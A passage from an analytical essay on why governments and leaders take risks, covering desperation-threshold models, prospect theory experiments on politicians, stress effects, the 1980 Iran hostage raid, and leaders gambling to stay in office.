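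If the gamble will still be available after the deadline, any chance of recovery makes it better to wait. If it won't be, waiting is better only when the chance of recovery exceeds 40 per cent. In Iran, the shortening nights threatened to make the rescue raid impossible. On this reasoning, a president who cared only about getting the hostages out should have let the season pass without a raid only if he thought negotiation was more likely to succeed.

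A deadline favours the gamble only if there is also a threshold or the gamble has the higher average. If every point counts equally, a government that has run out of time will keep the steady measure, because its 40 points are better than the gamble's average of 32.

A government can reduce its chance of success by acting too early or too late. If it believes the deadline is now but has one more period, it takes a 40 per cent chance instead of a 70 per cent chance. If the deadline is now and it waits, it can no longer gamble and is left with a steady measure that fails, so its chance falls from 40 per cent to zero. Let d be the probability that the deadline is real. Gambling now gives a chance of 0.4, and waiting gives (1 − d) × 0.7, so the government should gamble if d is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If a false deadline would mean that two more periods remain rather than one, this threshold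 rises to 53 per cent.

The same calculation applies to a disaster that might ruin every option during the wait. A government doesn't have to be certain of a deadline to act on it, but in this example the gamble would not be justified if the government thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the deadline was real. Anyone who wants the gamble has a motive to exaggerate the deadline. A government that gambles because of an exaggerated deadline will find the mistake hard to discover, because it can't observe whether the steady measure would have recovered. A government that waits will see whether the deadline passes harmlessly.

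### The desperation threshold model

Threshold reasoning may also explain why some studies find that poverty makes people avoid risk, while others find that it makes them take more. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) argue in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* that both findings can be right. Their desperation threshold model assumes that people cannot satisfy a basic need in small fractions. For instance, a landlord can evict a tenant who pays 90 per cent of the rent. Extra money is therefore worth little to someone far below the threshold, a great deal to someone near it, and less to someone well above it.

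Biologists had already described the same pattern in animals. A small bird in winter must eat enough during the day to survive the night. If a reliable feeding place provides just enough, the bird should stay there, but if it provides too little, the bird should try a place that usually has less food and occasionally has a lot.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, gives the value of resources as

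U(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) + x/50

where x is the distance from the threshold and the second term applies only above it. To illustrate, offer people an even chance of gaining or losing 2 units. Someone 2 units above the threshold has a value of 0.92 now and would average 0.78 with the gamble, so she refuses. Someone 2 units below has a value of 0.12 now and would average 0.26, so she accepts. Someone 20 units above is indifferent, since both choices are worth 1.40. All three value resources by the same formula, so their different choices reflect their circumstances and not their taste for risk. In the terms used for governments earlier, only the baseline differs.

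The extra caution just above the threshold could help to explain why governments refuse reforms for so long. Suppose that the threshold is 50 points, the current policy yields 55, and a reform has an even chance of yielding 90 or 40. The reform yields 65 on average, but it has a 50% chance of falling below the threshold, so a government that cares mainly about passing will refuse it. If the current policy's yield declines to 45, the same government will accept the reform, because an even chance of passing is better than certain failure. Ministers or households can therefore seem overcautious one year and reckless the next, even though their goals have not changed.

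### How well the model fits households

In laboratory experiments, people usually behave as the model predicts. *The desperation threshold*, a doctoral thesis by Du Buisson de Courson (2026), reviews experiments in which participants had to collect a minimum number of points to earn money. They chose the risky option more often when the safe one would leave them short. One experiment, by Mishra and colleagues, also varied whether the choices were described as gains or losses. The description affected what participants chose, but the shortfall had a considerably larger effect. In the games reported in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, participants below a threshold were more likely to steal from one another, though the most they could lose was a small cash bonus.

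A 1974 study by Kunreuther and Wright, described in Du Buisson de Courson's thesis, looked at farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South. They could grow food, or grow a cash crop (jute or cotton) and buy food with the proceeds. The cash crop often brought in more food on average, but it made the yearly amount two to five times as variable. Farmers with medium-sized plots planted a smaller share of their land with the cash crop than those with large plots, as the caution prediction implies. The trend reversed among the very smallest farms, where farmers planted a high proportion of the cash crop.

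The 2025 paper tested the model on 472 adults, 232 in France and 240 in Britain. They received a monthly survey for 12 months from September 2022 and completed about ten on average. Each survey offered seven choices between a 50 per cent chance of €800 and a sure amount, which rose from €100 to €700. Someone who compared only the average payoffs would take the gamble the three times the sure amount was below €400, and be indifferent at €400. The participants took it 2.3 times on average.

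De Courson and colleagues measured resources objectively, by comparing household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy, and subjectively, by asking participants to rate their risk of destitution, of losing a suitable home and of losing a suitable job. Before the analysis, they published their prediction that risk-taking would be high among the worst-off, fall as resources rose towards the threshold, and then increase again, forming a V on a graph.

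They found the V when they used the subjective measure and fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. Only 3.9 per cent of the answers lay below that point. Below it, a fall of one standard deviation in resources went with a rise of 1.07 standard deviations in risk-taking, while above it the same fall went with a drop of 0.055. The slope was about 19 times as steep below the turning point as above it, but this ratio depends heavily on where the turning point is placed. A turning point with 11 per cent of the answers below it fitted the data almost as well, and the thesis's appendix gives slopes of 0.335 and 0.067 for it, a ratio of five.

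The other methods gave little support for the V shape. With the objective measure of resources, the slope below the turning point was practically zero. When the researchers fitted smooth curves instead of two straight lines, the curves were not significantly better than a single straight line for either measure.

There is firmer evidence that poor people differ more from one another in their attitude to gambles. The table shows how often participants refused every gamble and how often they accepted more than four, which meant preferring the gamble to a sure amount of at least €500.

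| Group of answers | Accepted more than four gambles | Refused every gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 12% | 23.7% |

The increase in extreme gambling was statistically significant only for the subjective measure, and it rests on about 29 of 243 answers. Even in that group, people who refused every gamble were twice as common as extreme gamblers. The gambles were hypothetical, and the panel was not representative of either country. The study also can't show that poverty caused the choices. An anxious person might rate the risk of destitution as high and also be more willing to gamble, for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

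In another recent study, *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people with very low incomes in France. They found much more caution than desperation. Most people just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating, stealing and similar risks appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship, when people had no outside help.

The model is also hard to refute, because it allows a loss of income to make people either more or less cautious, depending on where they started. If a researcher locates the threshold only after seeing who gambled, almost any result will fit. Du Buisson de Courson replies that experiments set the threshold in advance, and that some patterns would contradict the model, such as a peak in risk-taking among people with middling resources. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it helps less with historical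 cases, where nobody set the threshold beforehand.

### From households to states

The thesis extends the model to politics, but mainly to how populations behave. It suggests that people will put up with a bad government while they can meet their basic needs, and may rebel once they can't. Its main example is Scott's account of Vietnam and Burma, where colonial governments demanded fixed taxes even after poor harvests, and violence broke out in 1930 and 1931. A cabinet choosing a policy for a whole country is a different kind of decision-maker from the many households in this example, each with its own threshold.

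It is much less clear what a cabinet needs. One minister may think the banks must survive while another cares most about keeping unemployment down, and sometimes the threshold matters only to the leader. A historian who knows that the government gambled can easily pick whichever goal it was about to miss as the threshold.

States also usually have more left to lose than a destitute household, which may have little, partly because welfare and bankruptcy law limit its losses. In the Iranian case, it was far better for the hostages to remain alive in captivity than to die in a failed raid, and negotiators could still free them, as they eventually did. The case looks like a threshold problem if the only goal was to bring the hostages home, but treating the two outcomes as equal failures would have overstated the case for the rescue.

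A player of red and black can lose only her own money, but a government's failed gamble can ruin people who had no say in it. Officials may feel that they have nothing left to lose, and their choice can fit the threshold model but be bad for the country, because the public still has a great deal to lose.

States also have more ways than individuals to make a threshold less binding. They can borrow, ask allies for help, postpone a payment or give up a target. Wolff and colleagues found that even very poor people often relied on family and institutions, so their personal income was a poor guide to the resources they could draw on. Income is an even poorer guide for a government with a central bank and foreign lenders.

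These objections weaken the household studies as evidence of how governments choose, but they don't change the arithmetic. If a government faces a threshold that the steady measure will miss, the gamble still offers the better chance of meeting it. A better test would use written thresholds that predate the decision, such as the minimum capital that a state bank must hold or the debt limit in a loan agreement. Researchers could then check whether governments become more cautious as they near a limit and more willing to gamble once they have breached it.

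## How losses, stress and time pressure affect decision-makers

In the threshold models, people gamble because no safer option would meet their goal, and their attitude to risk never changes. Psychologists have found that this attitude can change. A person may refuse a gamble when she thinks about what she could gain, but accept an equivalent one when she thinks about what she is about to lose. Stress and time pressure also affect how people choose between safe and risky options, though not always in the same direction.

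### Gains, losses and the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people judge the possible outcomes of a gamble as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Economists had long assumed that people judge a gamble by the position they could end up in, such as how much money they would have. The reference point is often the present situation, but it can also be something a person has lost or hopes to get.

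The usual formulas come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). For a gain or a loss of x units,

value of a gain = x^α

value of a loss = −λ × x^α

The exponent α is about 0.88 for a typical participant. Because it is below 1, each further unit counts for less than the one before, so 600 deaths count as about 1.43 times as bad as 400, rather than 1.5 times. The loss factor λ is about 2.25, so losing something hurts more than twice as much as gaining it pleases.

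Tversky and Kahneman showed the effect of the reference point with an invented epidemic in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Without action, a disease will kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 participants, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Most of this group chose the gamble.

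The formulas reproduce this reversal:

200 saved for certain = 200^0.88 ≈ 106

one-third chance of 600 saved = 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

400 deaths for certain = −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439

two-thirds chance of 600 deaths = 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418

The loss factor doesn't affect the choice here because it multiplies both losses. People gamble because the last 200 deaths add less per death to the score than the first 400.

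On these numbers, the gamble is only slightly more attractive than the certain programme. If the chance of 600 deaths rose from 67 to just over 70 per cent, the certain programme would become the better choice. A decision-maker with this curve would therefore accept about 20 extra deaths on average for the chance of losing nobody.

People also distort probabilities, and this can matter more than the curve. In the 1992 version of the theory, a loss with probability p receives the weight

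w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ at 0.69, the usual value for losses, a two-thirds chance counts as only 56 per cent, but a one-in-a-thousand chance as about eight in a thousand. With these weights, the gamble in the epidemic example remains attractive until the chance of 600 deaths reaches about five in six, which means 500 deaths on average.

The weights also mean that losses do not always lead to gambling. People tend to take risks to escape a likely loss, but will pay more to insure against a very unlikely one than it would cost them on average. The theory therefore predicts that a government expecting its banks to fail next month will gamble to avoid the loss, while one that fears a meteorite strike will pay generously for protection.

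### When a losing government still refuses

In the epidemic problem, both programmes save the same number of people on average, so a small change in attitude can settle the choice. In the running example, the gamble's 40 per cent chance of 80 points is worth less on average than the steady 40 points left after the crisis. Suppose the government still thinks of the earlier 60 points as normal. Leaving the probability weights aside,

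steady measure = −2.25 × 20^0.88 ≈ −31

gamble = 0.4 × 20^0.88 − 0.6 × 2.25 × 60^0.88 ≈ −44

The government refuses the gamble, even though it sees itself as losing. Including the probability weights (with an exponent of 0.61 for gains) raises the gamble's value to about −38, which is still too low for the government to accept it.

The reference point does affect how good the gamble would have to be for the same government to accept it. The table gives the lowest acceptable probability of the 80-point outcome, again without weights. A government that compared only averages would accept the gamble at 50 per cent.

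| Reference point | How the steady 40 points look | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | no change | 69% |
| 60 | a loss of 20 | 53% |
| 80 | a loss of 40 | 46% |

A government that has got used to 40 points, as people often do after a while, is very cautious because it sees the gamble as risking 40 points to win another 40. One that still measures itself against 60 points is much more willing to gamble, but slightly more cautious than a government that compares averages. Only a government that feels entitled to 80 points will accept a gamble with a lower average than the steady measure, and even then the chance of success has to be close to half.

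Prospect theory's predictions therefore depend on the reference point, which it does not specify. In *Why and how do Political Actors Pursue Risky Reforms?*, Vis and van Kersbergen (2007) use the theory to argue that governments cut popular welfare programmes only when they find their current situation unacceptable. They acknowledge that this invites a circular argument, in which a researcher sees a government take a risk and concludes that it must have felt it was losing. They address this by treating the status quo as the reference point. That is reasonable for welfare programmes, which voters defend strongly, but less so when a crisis has just destroyed the status quo.

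### Experiments on politicians

Politicians might be less prone to such effects than students, since they make difficult decisions for a living. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested this on members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They gave a version of the epidemic problem to 154 members, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the results by wording:

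| Group | Chose the gamble, wording about lives saved | Chose the gamble, wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

The members were at least as sensitive to the wording as the citizens were. The pattern was clear in Belgium and Canada but not in Israel, where only 29 members took part and the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a second round of interviews, Sheffer and colleagues described a government loan programme for small businesses that had cost $500 million and recovered less than planned. The department running it wanted another $100 million. Of 382 members, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. The researchers interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep spending because of earlier losses. However, members were no more likely to continue when the loss was $200 million (81 per cent)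 than when it was $50 million (86 per cent). Officials in the story predicted that the extension would pay for itself and recover the earlier shortfall, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to vote yes. The result may show that politicians trust officials more than citizens do.

In a third experiment, members and citizens chose between an economic plan with 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent deficit, and one with 5 per cent growth and a 5 per cent deficit. The researchers described one of the plans, selected at random, as existing policy. Of the 377 members, 67 per cent chose the plan described as existing policy, as did 64 per cent of citizens. About 66 per cent of members supported the high-growth plan when it was the existing policy, compared with about 31 per cent when it was the alternative.

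Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament choices for real money and invented political decisions. The members' answers departed from standard decision theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people's did. When a decision involved both votes and policy, their reference point seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, add that the members distorted probabilities less than the students in the comparison group. They also describe a meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer, which found that experiments usually have similar effects on elites and the public.

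The evidence on whether public scrutiny makes politicians more careful is mixed. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified epidemic problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. The wording again affected their choices. Reminding them that they were accountable to voters made them more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to run for office again. A similar reminder had no clear effect in the three-country study, where 54 per cent of members chose the gamble with a strong reminder and 60 per cent without one, a difference well within the range of chance.

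These studies are good evidence that experience in politics does not protect people from framing effects. They are weaker evidence about how governments behave, because the politicians decided alone, within minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The epidemic problem also provides little evidence about whether politicians would accept a gamble that was clearly worse on average.

### Threat and rigidity

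Research on organisations seems to predict the opposite. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that people under threat become less flexible, paying attention to fewer things and relying more on what they already know. Organisations react similarly, as leaders consult fewer people and make more decisions themselves. The result is usually a familiar response, which works well if the threat resembles earlier ones but can be disastrous if it is new.

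On this view, a threatened government will cling to its routines, while prospect theory suggests that it may try something desperate. But the two theories are partly about different things. A familiar response can be risky. An army that always answers border incidents with a raid is being rigid when it orders another, yet the outcome may be very uncertain. Experiments on prospect theory also reveal little about how people search for options, because the experimenter supplies them. Threat could both narrow the options a government considers and make the riskiest of them more attractive.

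According to McDermott, the Carter administration considered the same five options from the start of the Iranian hostage crisis, and each adviser reasoned from a favourite precedent. These precedents supported the cautious option and the dangerous one equally well. Vance thought of earlier cases in which patience had brought captives home, such as the capture of the American ship *Pueblo*. Brzezinski hoped to repeat Israel's 1976 raid at Entebbe, which freed hostages from an airport in Uganda.

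### Stress, haste and a pandemic

Laboratory studies of stress often find different effects for gains and losses. In *Acute Stress Modulates Risk Taking in Financial Decision Making* (2009), Porcelli and Delgado had participants hold a hand in ice-cold water before choosing between gambles. Stress made them more cautious with gains and more willing to take risks with losses, strengthening the pattern that prospect theory describes. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), a meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand, found that stress on average increased risk-taking and reward-seeking, mainly in tasks where these were a bad strategy.

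Prolonged stress may have a different effect. *COVID-19 Enhanced Diminishing Sensitivity in Prospect-Theory Risk Preferences* (Ikeda, Yamamura and Tsutsui, 2023) discusses an experiment in which Kandasamy and colleagues used a drug to raise volunteers' levels of the stress hormone cortisol. The volunteers became more cautious, but their choices involved only gains.

Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people take more or fewer risks when they face losses. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found in *Tempus Fugit* (2013) that hurried people became more cautious with losses, while their choices about gains stayed the same. *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking* (2017), by Kirchler and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries. Participants who had to answer within seven seconds took more risks with losses than those who had to wait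 before answering, and fewer with gains, though the result for gains was less robust. The second study deserves more weight because it is larger and accounts for hurried people making more random errors. Still, choosing between two sums of money in seconds is very different from choosing a policy over several days, so these results may not apply to governments.

Ikeda and colleagues followed people through a real emergency. They surveyed the same 2,894 people in Japan five times between 13 March and 15 June 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Each time they asked for the most that participants would pay to insure themselves against two imaginary losses:

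| Imaginary loss | Average cost of the risk | Mean payment, first survey | Mean payment, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of losing ¥100,000 | ¥50,000 | ¥7,999 | ¥4,806 |
| 0.1% chance of losing ¥5 million | ¥5,000 | ¥19,157 | ¥9,012 |

As prospect theory predicts, participants paid far too little to cover the likely loss and too much to cover the rare one. Over the spring they became more willing to bear both risks. The sharpest change came between late March and the survey of 10 to 13 April, days after the prime minister declared a state of emergency in seven prefectures. Local infection rates explained little once the researchers accounted for the survey date, which suggests people were reacting to national events.

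Ikeda and colleagues conclude that the pandemic made people less sensitive to large losses. Earlier studies had often found that disasters make people more cautious. In one, Wuhan residents who were more exposed to the pandemic put less of their wealth into risky assets in a hypothetical choice. But most of those studies asked about gains. If people's sensitivity to each additional gain or loss fell faster as the amounts grew, they would be more cautious with gains and take more risks with losses. Boutin and colleagues found both effects in a study in Burkina Faso.

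A simpler explanation of the Japanese results is that people became less willing to pay for any insurance. The researchers checked whether lack of money was the cause, and found that the poorest tenth tended to change less than the others. But they calculated two parameters for each person from two answers, so the answers can't test the formulas behind them. There was also no comparison group that avoided the pandemic, and some of the change may come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

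### Conditions that could reconcile the findings

Differences in people's reference points explain some of the conflict. People who measure outcomes from the status quo dislike giving it up, as the politicians did when choosing between economic plans. But those who compare the status quo with something better that they have lost see it as a loss, which gives them a reason to leave it. Loss aversion can therefore help explain why a government does nothing for years and then suddenly gambles, since it need only have stopped regarding its situation as acceptable.

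A gamble's appeal also depends on whether it could remove the loss completely. The gamble in the epidemic problem offers a chance that nobody dies. In the running example with a reference point of 60, part of the gamble's best outcome is a gain, and gains count for less than half as much as losses of the same size. A plan that might restore exactly what was lost should therefore attract more support than one that might achieve more at longer odds.

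Threat rigidity probably matters most when officials have to come up with their own options, and framing probably matters most when someone else has already prepared a choice between a sure loss and a gamble. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied both. If it is right, whoever drafts a minister's options has much influence over how much risk the government takes.

### The reference point in the Oval Office

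McDermott argues that Carter kept comparing his situation with the time before the embassy fell, when no Americans were captive. Vance had in effect accepted the hostages' captivity as a new starting point. He thought mainly about lives, and since none had been lost, military action could only make things worse. Brzezinski thought about national prestige, which had already suffered. Hamilton Jordan, the White House chief of staff, thought about Carter's re-election and hoped a rescue would show that the president was not indecisive. Carter was closer to Vance than to Brzezinski, both personally and politically, but McDermott argues that he sided with Brzezinski because both men saw themselves as losing.

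She has evidence for the losses that doesn't depend on the decision itself. Carter led Ronald Reagan by two to one in the polls in December 1979 but fell behind shortly before he approved the raid. He lost the New York and Connecticut primaries in March, and in a *Time* poll late that month, 60 per cent of the public thought he was too soft on Iran. He also rejected mining Iran's harbours, which fits her account because mining would have punished Iran without bringing anyone home.

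Vance resembles the government in the earlier table that has got used to 40 points, and Carter the one that still expects 60. That difference alone could have divided them, but they also disagreed about what was likely to happen. Vance feared that a raid might cause deaths and that the Iranians could respond by seizing American journalists in Tehran. He expected the captors to release the hostages once holding them was no longer useful. Brzezinski thought the raid had a reasonably good chance of success, and had told Carter that the hostages might otherwise remain captive through the summer or longer. These forecasts would lead to opposite recommendations even from people with the same reference point.

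Brzezinski had also asked for a rescue plan on 6 November, two days after the embassy fell. The five months of setbacks that followed therefore can't have caused his preference, which may have come from his long-held views about American power. McDermott herself calls him a realist and Vance an idealist.

The timing is also a problem for her account. Carter was already losing in November, so a sense of loss alone can't explain why he waited until April. A defender of prospect theory could reply that, until negotiations collapsed, they also offered a way to recover everything at less risk. That is plausible, but then the falling baseline explains the timing, and the attitude to risk explains at most why Carter did not keep waiting.

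McDermott's study of an earlier decision shows how easily the theory can fit whatever happened. In October 1979, Carter let the exiled Shah enter the United States for medical treatment, after previously refusing. McDermott sees this as a risk taken by a president who had begun to lose. After the hostages were seized, Carter pressed the Shah, who was still ill, to leave, which she counts as another risk. Both decisions had dangers, but if both count as gambles, it is hard to say which choice would have counted against the theory.

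Carter's conduct on the night of the raid is better evidence, because the planners had decided in advance that the mission needed at least six working helicopters. Only five were fit to continue from the landing site in the desert. Brzezinski, alone with the president, considered urging him to go on "in a daring single stroke for the big prize", but decided to do so only if the commander on the ground agreed. Carter called the mission off. If he had been willing to accept poor odds for a chance to win everything back, he would have had a reason to continue with five helicopters. His decision to stop fits better with the view that he had approved the raid because he thought the original odds were good.

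## When leaders gamble to keep office

A leader who does not like risk and judges the odds correctly may still choose a gamble that is bad for the country. Suppose that, in the running example after the crisis, voters will keep the leader only if the outcome reaches 50 points. The steady measure yields 40 points, so a leader who chooses it is certain to be removed. The gamble has a 40 per cent chance of yielding 80 points, which gives the leader a 40 per cent chance of staying in office. Citizens who value every point equally lose 8 points on average if the leader gambles.

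Political scientists say that leaders gamble for resurrection when they choose a risky policy because only an unlikely success would keep them in office. The idea comes from corporate finance. Michael Jensen and William Meckling suggested in 1976 that a firm's managers may prefer a risky investment to a better one when bankruptcy is close, because they benefit if it succeeds and the firm's creditors bear much of the loss if it fails.

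The leader and the citizens want the same thing if the country itself needs 50 points, but their interests conflict if only the leader needs 50 points, to stay in office. Most leaders presumably care about both the country and their jobs. For them, staying in office works like the earlier bonus for passing a threshold, so they will gamble if it is worth more to them than 20 points of public welfare.

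A secure leader can fail the public in the opposite way, by being too cautious. Like a government just above its threshold, the leader may refuse a reform that is better on average because it adds a small risk of losing office.

### Judging leaders by results

Voters could prevent such gambles if they knew what the leader knows and judged the decision itself. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why voters can rarely do this in foreign conflicts. A head of state knows much more than the public about the likely result of a war, and voters can't tell whether their leader is too eager to fight or too reluctant. They therefore have to judge by the result, even though wars are so uncertain that a sound decision may end badly.

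Removing every leader who loses a war is unfair to some good leaders. Suppose that careful leaders start only wars with a 60 per cent chance of success, while an equal number of reckless ones start wars with a 30 per cent chance. If each leader starts one war and voters remove everyone who loses, 36 per cent of those removed will be careful leaders.

The rule is still useful because it deters reckless leaders from starting wars. Suppose such a leader values office at 100 points and a victory at another 50. Then

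staying at peace = 100

war, if voters remove losers = 0.3 × 150 = 45

war, if voters keep losers = 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 100 = 115

The threat of removal keeps this leader at peace. But for a leader who is already losing a war and has a 10 per cent chance of turning it around, withdrawing is worth nothing and fighting on is worth 0.1 × 150 = 15. That leader will continue a war that well-informed voters would end. Downs and Rocke conclude that the mechanism needed to deter adventurous leaders also causes gambling for resurrection.

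If voters promised to forgive leaders who withdraw in time, a reckless leader could start a war, see how it went and pull out without losing office. Starting the war would again be worth 115 points. But punishing every defeat gives timid leaders another reason to avoid wars that voters would support.

### Gambles that everyone can foresee

Leaders may gamble even if they have no secrets. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, assume that everyone knows how a conflict is likely to end and what both leaders want. Each leader needs the support of a majority of some group, such as voters or a ruling elite, and its members are more likely to stay loyal when the outcome is good. If the group has n members and each supports the leader with probability x, the leader's chance of staying in office is roughly

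u(x) = Φ(√n × (x − ½))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the simplest case, x is also the outcome of the conflict on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 members, an outcome of 0.4 gives the leader an 8 per cent chance of staying, and an outcome of 0.6 gives a 92 per cent chance.

A leader who expects 0.4 will therefore prefer an even chance of 0.2 or 0.6. The average outcome is the same, but the chance of staying in office rises from 8 to 46 per cent. For a leader who expects 0.6, an even chance of 0.4 or 0.8 lowers the chance of staying in office from 92 to 54 per cent. The supporters would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a weak position, but the leader knows they would have no reason to keep that promise after a bad result.

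An opponent who sees the gamble coming could prevent it by offering better terms, provided some division of the disputed prize would keep both leaders in office. Suppose the winning leader needs half the prize to stay in office. If the losing leader needs only 40 per cent, they can settle. If the losing leader needs two-thirds, no division is enough for both, so the winner lets the loser gamble.

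Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing gamble that might bring the United States into the war. But by late 1916, German leaders expected to lose a long war. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty replied by asking where Germany would be by autumn if it had not used its submarines properly. On 2 April, President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

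Officials who cared only about Germany might have reasoned the same way if they thought any defeat would be ruinous. The evidence for a private motive is what German leaders wanted from the war. Conservatives hoped to avoid sharing political power with workers by rewarding them with annexed land and money from the defeated countries, and feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders also faced pressure from the working class, but they were willing to extend the vote, and did so in 1918. Germany's rulers might therefore have lost power after a compromise peace that the country itself could have survived.

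Goemans and Fey also argue that the submarines widened the range of possible outcomes without improving the average. This is harder to establish, because the navy promised to force Britain to negotiate before the Americans could intervene, and anyone who believed that promise could support the plan without wanting to gamble. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's position doesn't quite fit the model either. A member of parliament wrote in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose his post unless he gave in on submarines. If so, agreeing to the gamble protected him immediately, whether or not it later succeeded.

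### When voters expect a gamble

The same incentive could affect policy on jobs, crime or hospitals. *Electoral Gambles* (Cugnon de Sévricourt, 2025) models an incumbent who chooses how much effort to make and how risky a policy to adopt. Effort sets the average result, and able incumbents are willing to make more of it than weak ones. Voters see only the result and re-elect the incumbent if that result is more likely to have come from an able politician than from a weak one.

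Suppose an able incumbent's results average 60 points and a weak one's average 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. If voters re-elect anyone who scores above 50, the weak incumbent has a 16 per cent chance of re-election. A riskier policy with a standard deviation of 20 would raise that chance to 31 per cent, but would lower the able incumbent's from 84 to 69 per cent.

Voters who expect weak incumbents to gamble will distrust very good results. In this example, they will re-elect only those who score between about 48 and 86, because a higher score is more likely to come from a weak politician's lucky gamble. Gambling still helps the weak incumbent, who scores in that range 34 per cent of the time with the risky policy and 22 per cent with the safe one.

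In Cugnon de Sévricourt's model, able incumbents always take the least possible risk, while weak ones may take more if they value office highly enough. Higher pay or prestige usually benefits voters in such models because it makes politicians work harder, but in this one it may hurt voters by encouraging gambles. Term limits would remove the reason to gamble, but also the reason to work harder before an election.

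These results depend on the assumption that weak politicians dislike risk less than able ones. They also cover only equilibria in which politicians do not randomise, and such equilibria may not exist when office is very valuable. Real voters seem unlikely to dismiss a government because the economy had done too well. The model makes testable predictions, for instance that policy results should vary more under incumbents who can run again, but Cugnon de Sévricourt does not test them.

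The paper also suggests that a weak incumbent may spend too little on disaster preparedness as a gamble, because that leaves more to luck. But a simpler explanation for the same neglect would be that short-sighted voters give no credit for prevention.

### A leaked letter in Germany

Motives are hard to observe in politics, because a public vote is also a message to voters and a secret ballot leaves no record of who chose what. *Gambling for Re-election* (Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a leaked letter. In April 2021, Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its smaller Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), were choosing a joint candidate to succeed Chancellor Angela Merkel. The CDU's board backed its chairman, Armin Laschet. Seventy CDU members of parliament then signed a confidential letter opposing the board, in effect a vote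 for the CSU leader, Markus Söder. A newspaper reported on the letter without naming the signatories, but gave their names to the researchers.

Langtry and colleagues treat Söder as the riskier candidate. The two previous CSU candidates had lost despite good early polls, he had a reputation for changing his positions, and choosing him over the CDU's chairman could have thrown the party into turmoil months before an election. The researchers compared the signatures with a website's forecast, made a few days earlier, of each member's chance of winning their constituency. Among members standing again, those whose chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower were 2.9 points more likely to sign. A member with a 40 per cent chance would be about 15 points more likely to sign than one with a 90 per cent chance.

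This link might have had other causes. For instance, members who depended on Laschet might have kept their seats with his help. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using each member's winning margin in 2017, when nobody could foresee a contest between Laschet and Söder. Support for Söder was 1.2 points higher for each point by which the margin was smaller. The main result also held when the researchers accounted for survey data on local voters' opinions of Söder.

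They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how safe a seat is but should not otherwise affect the member's choice. They chose the CDU's share of the party vote in the same area in 1990, when only two of the 195 members in the study were candidates. This method gave a much larger effect, a rise of about 10.6 points in support for every 10-point fall in the chance of re-election. The estimate would be misleading, however, if areas with a long CDU tradition also tend to elect members who are more loyal to the CDU's leadership.

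The main estimate of 2.9 points is not very precise. With all the control variables included, chance alone would produce a link at least that strong nearly one time in ten. Langtry and colleagues report finding the effect only among members seeking re-election, but their estimate for the 42 who were not standing is 2.2 points, and it is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or well above 2.9. If departing members did respond in the same way, the wish for re-election could not explain their response.

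It is also debatable which candidate was riskier. At the time, MNI's *Laschet favourite for Union nomination but risks CDU out of govt*, a note on financial markets, described the CDU leadership's backing of Laschet as the risky decision because he was so far behind Söder. MNI seems to have meant danger rather than a wide range of possible outcomes. Even so, Söder's popularity is a simpler explanation for the letter. Members in close races had much to gain from a popular candidate, while those in safe seats could be loyal at little risk to themselves.

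Langtry and colleagues reply that Söder's popularity was the same for everyone and so cannot explain why members differed. This answer is incomplete, because a few extra points of support matter more in a close race than in a safe seat. Looking separately at members whose chances were well below even would help. If they were gambling, they should have favoured Söder more than members in even races did. If his popularity was the reason, support for him should have been strongest in even races, where a few votes could decide the result.

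### Insecure leaders and conflict

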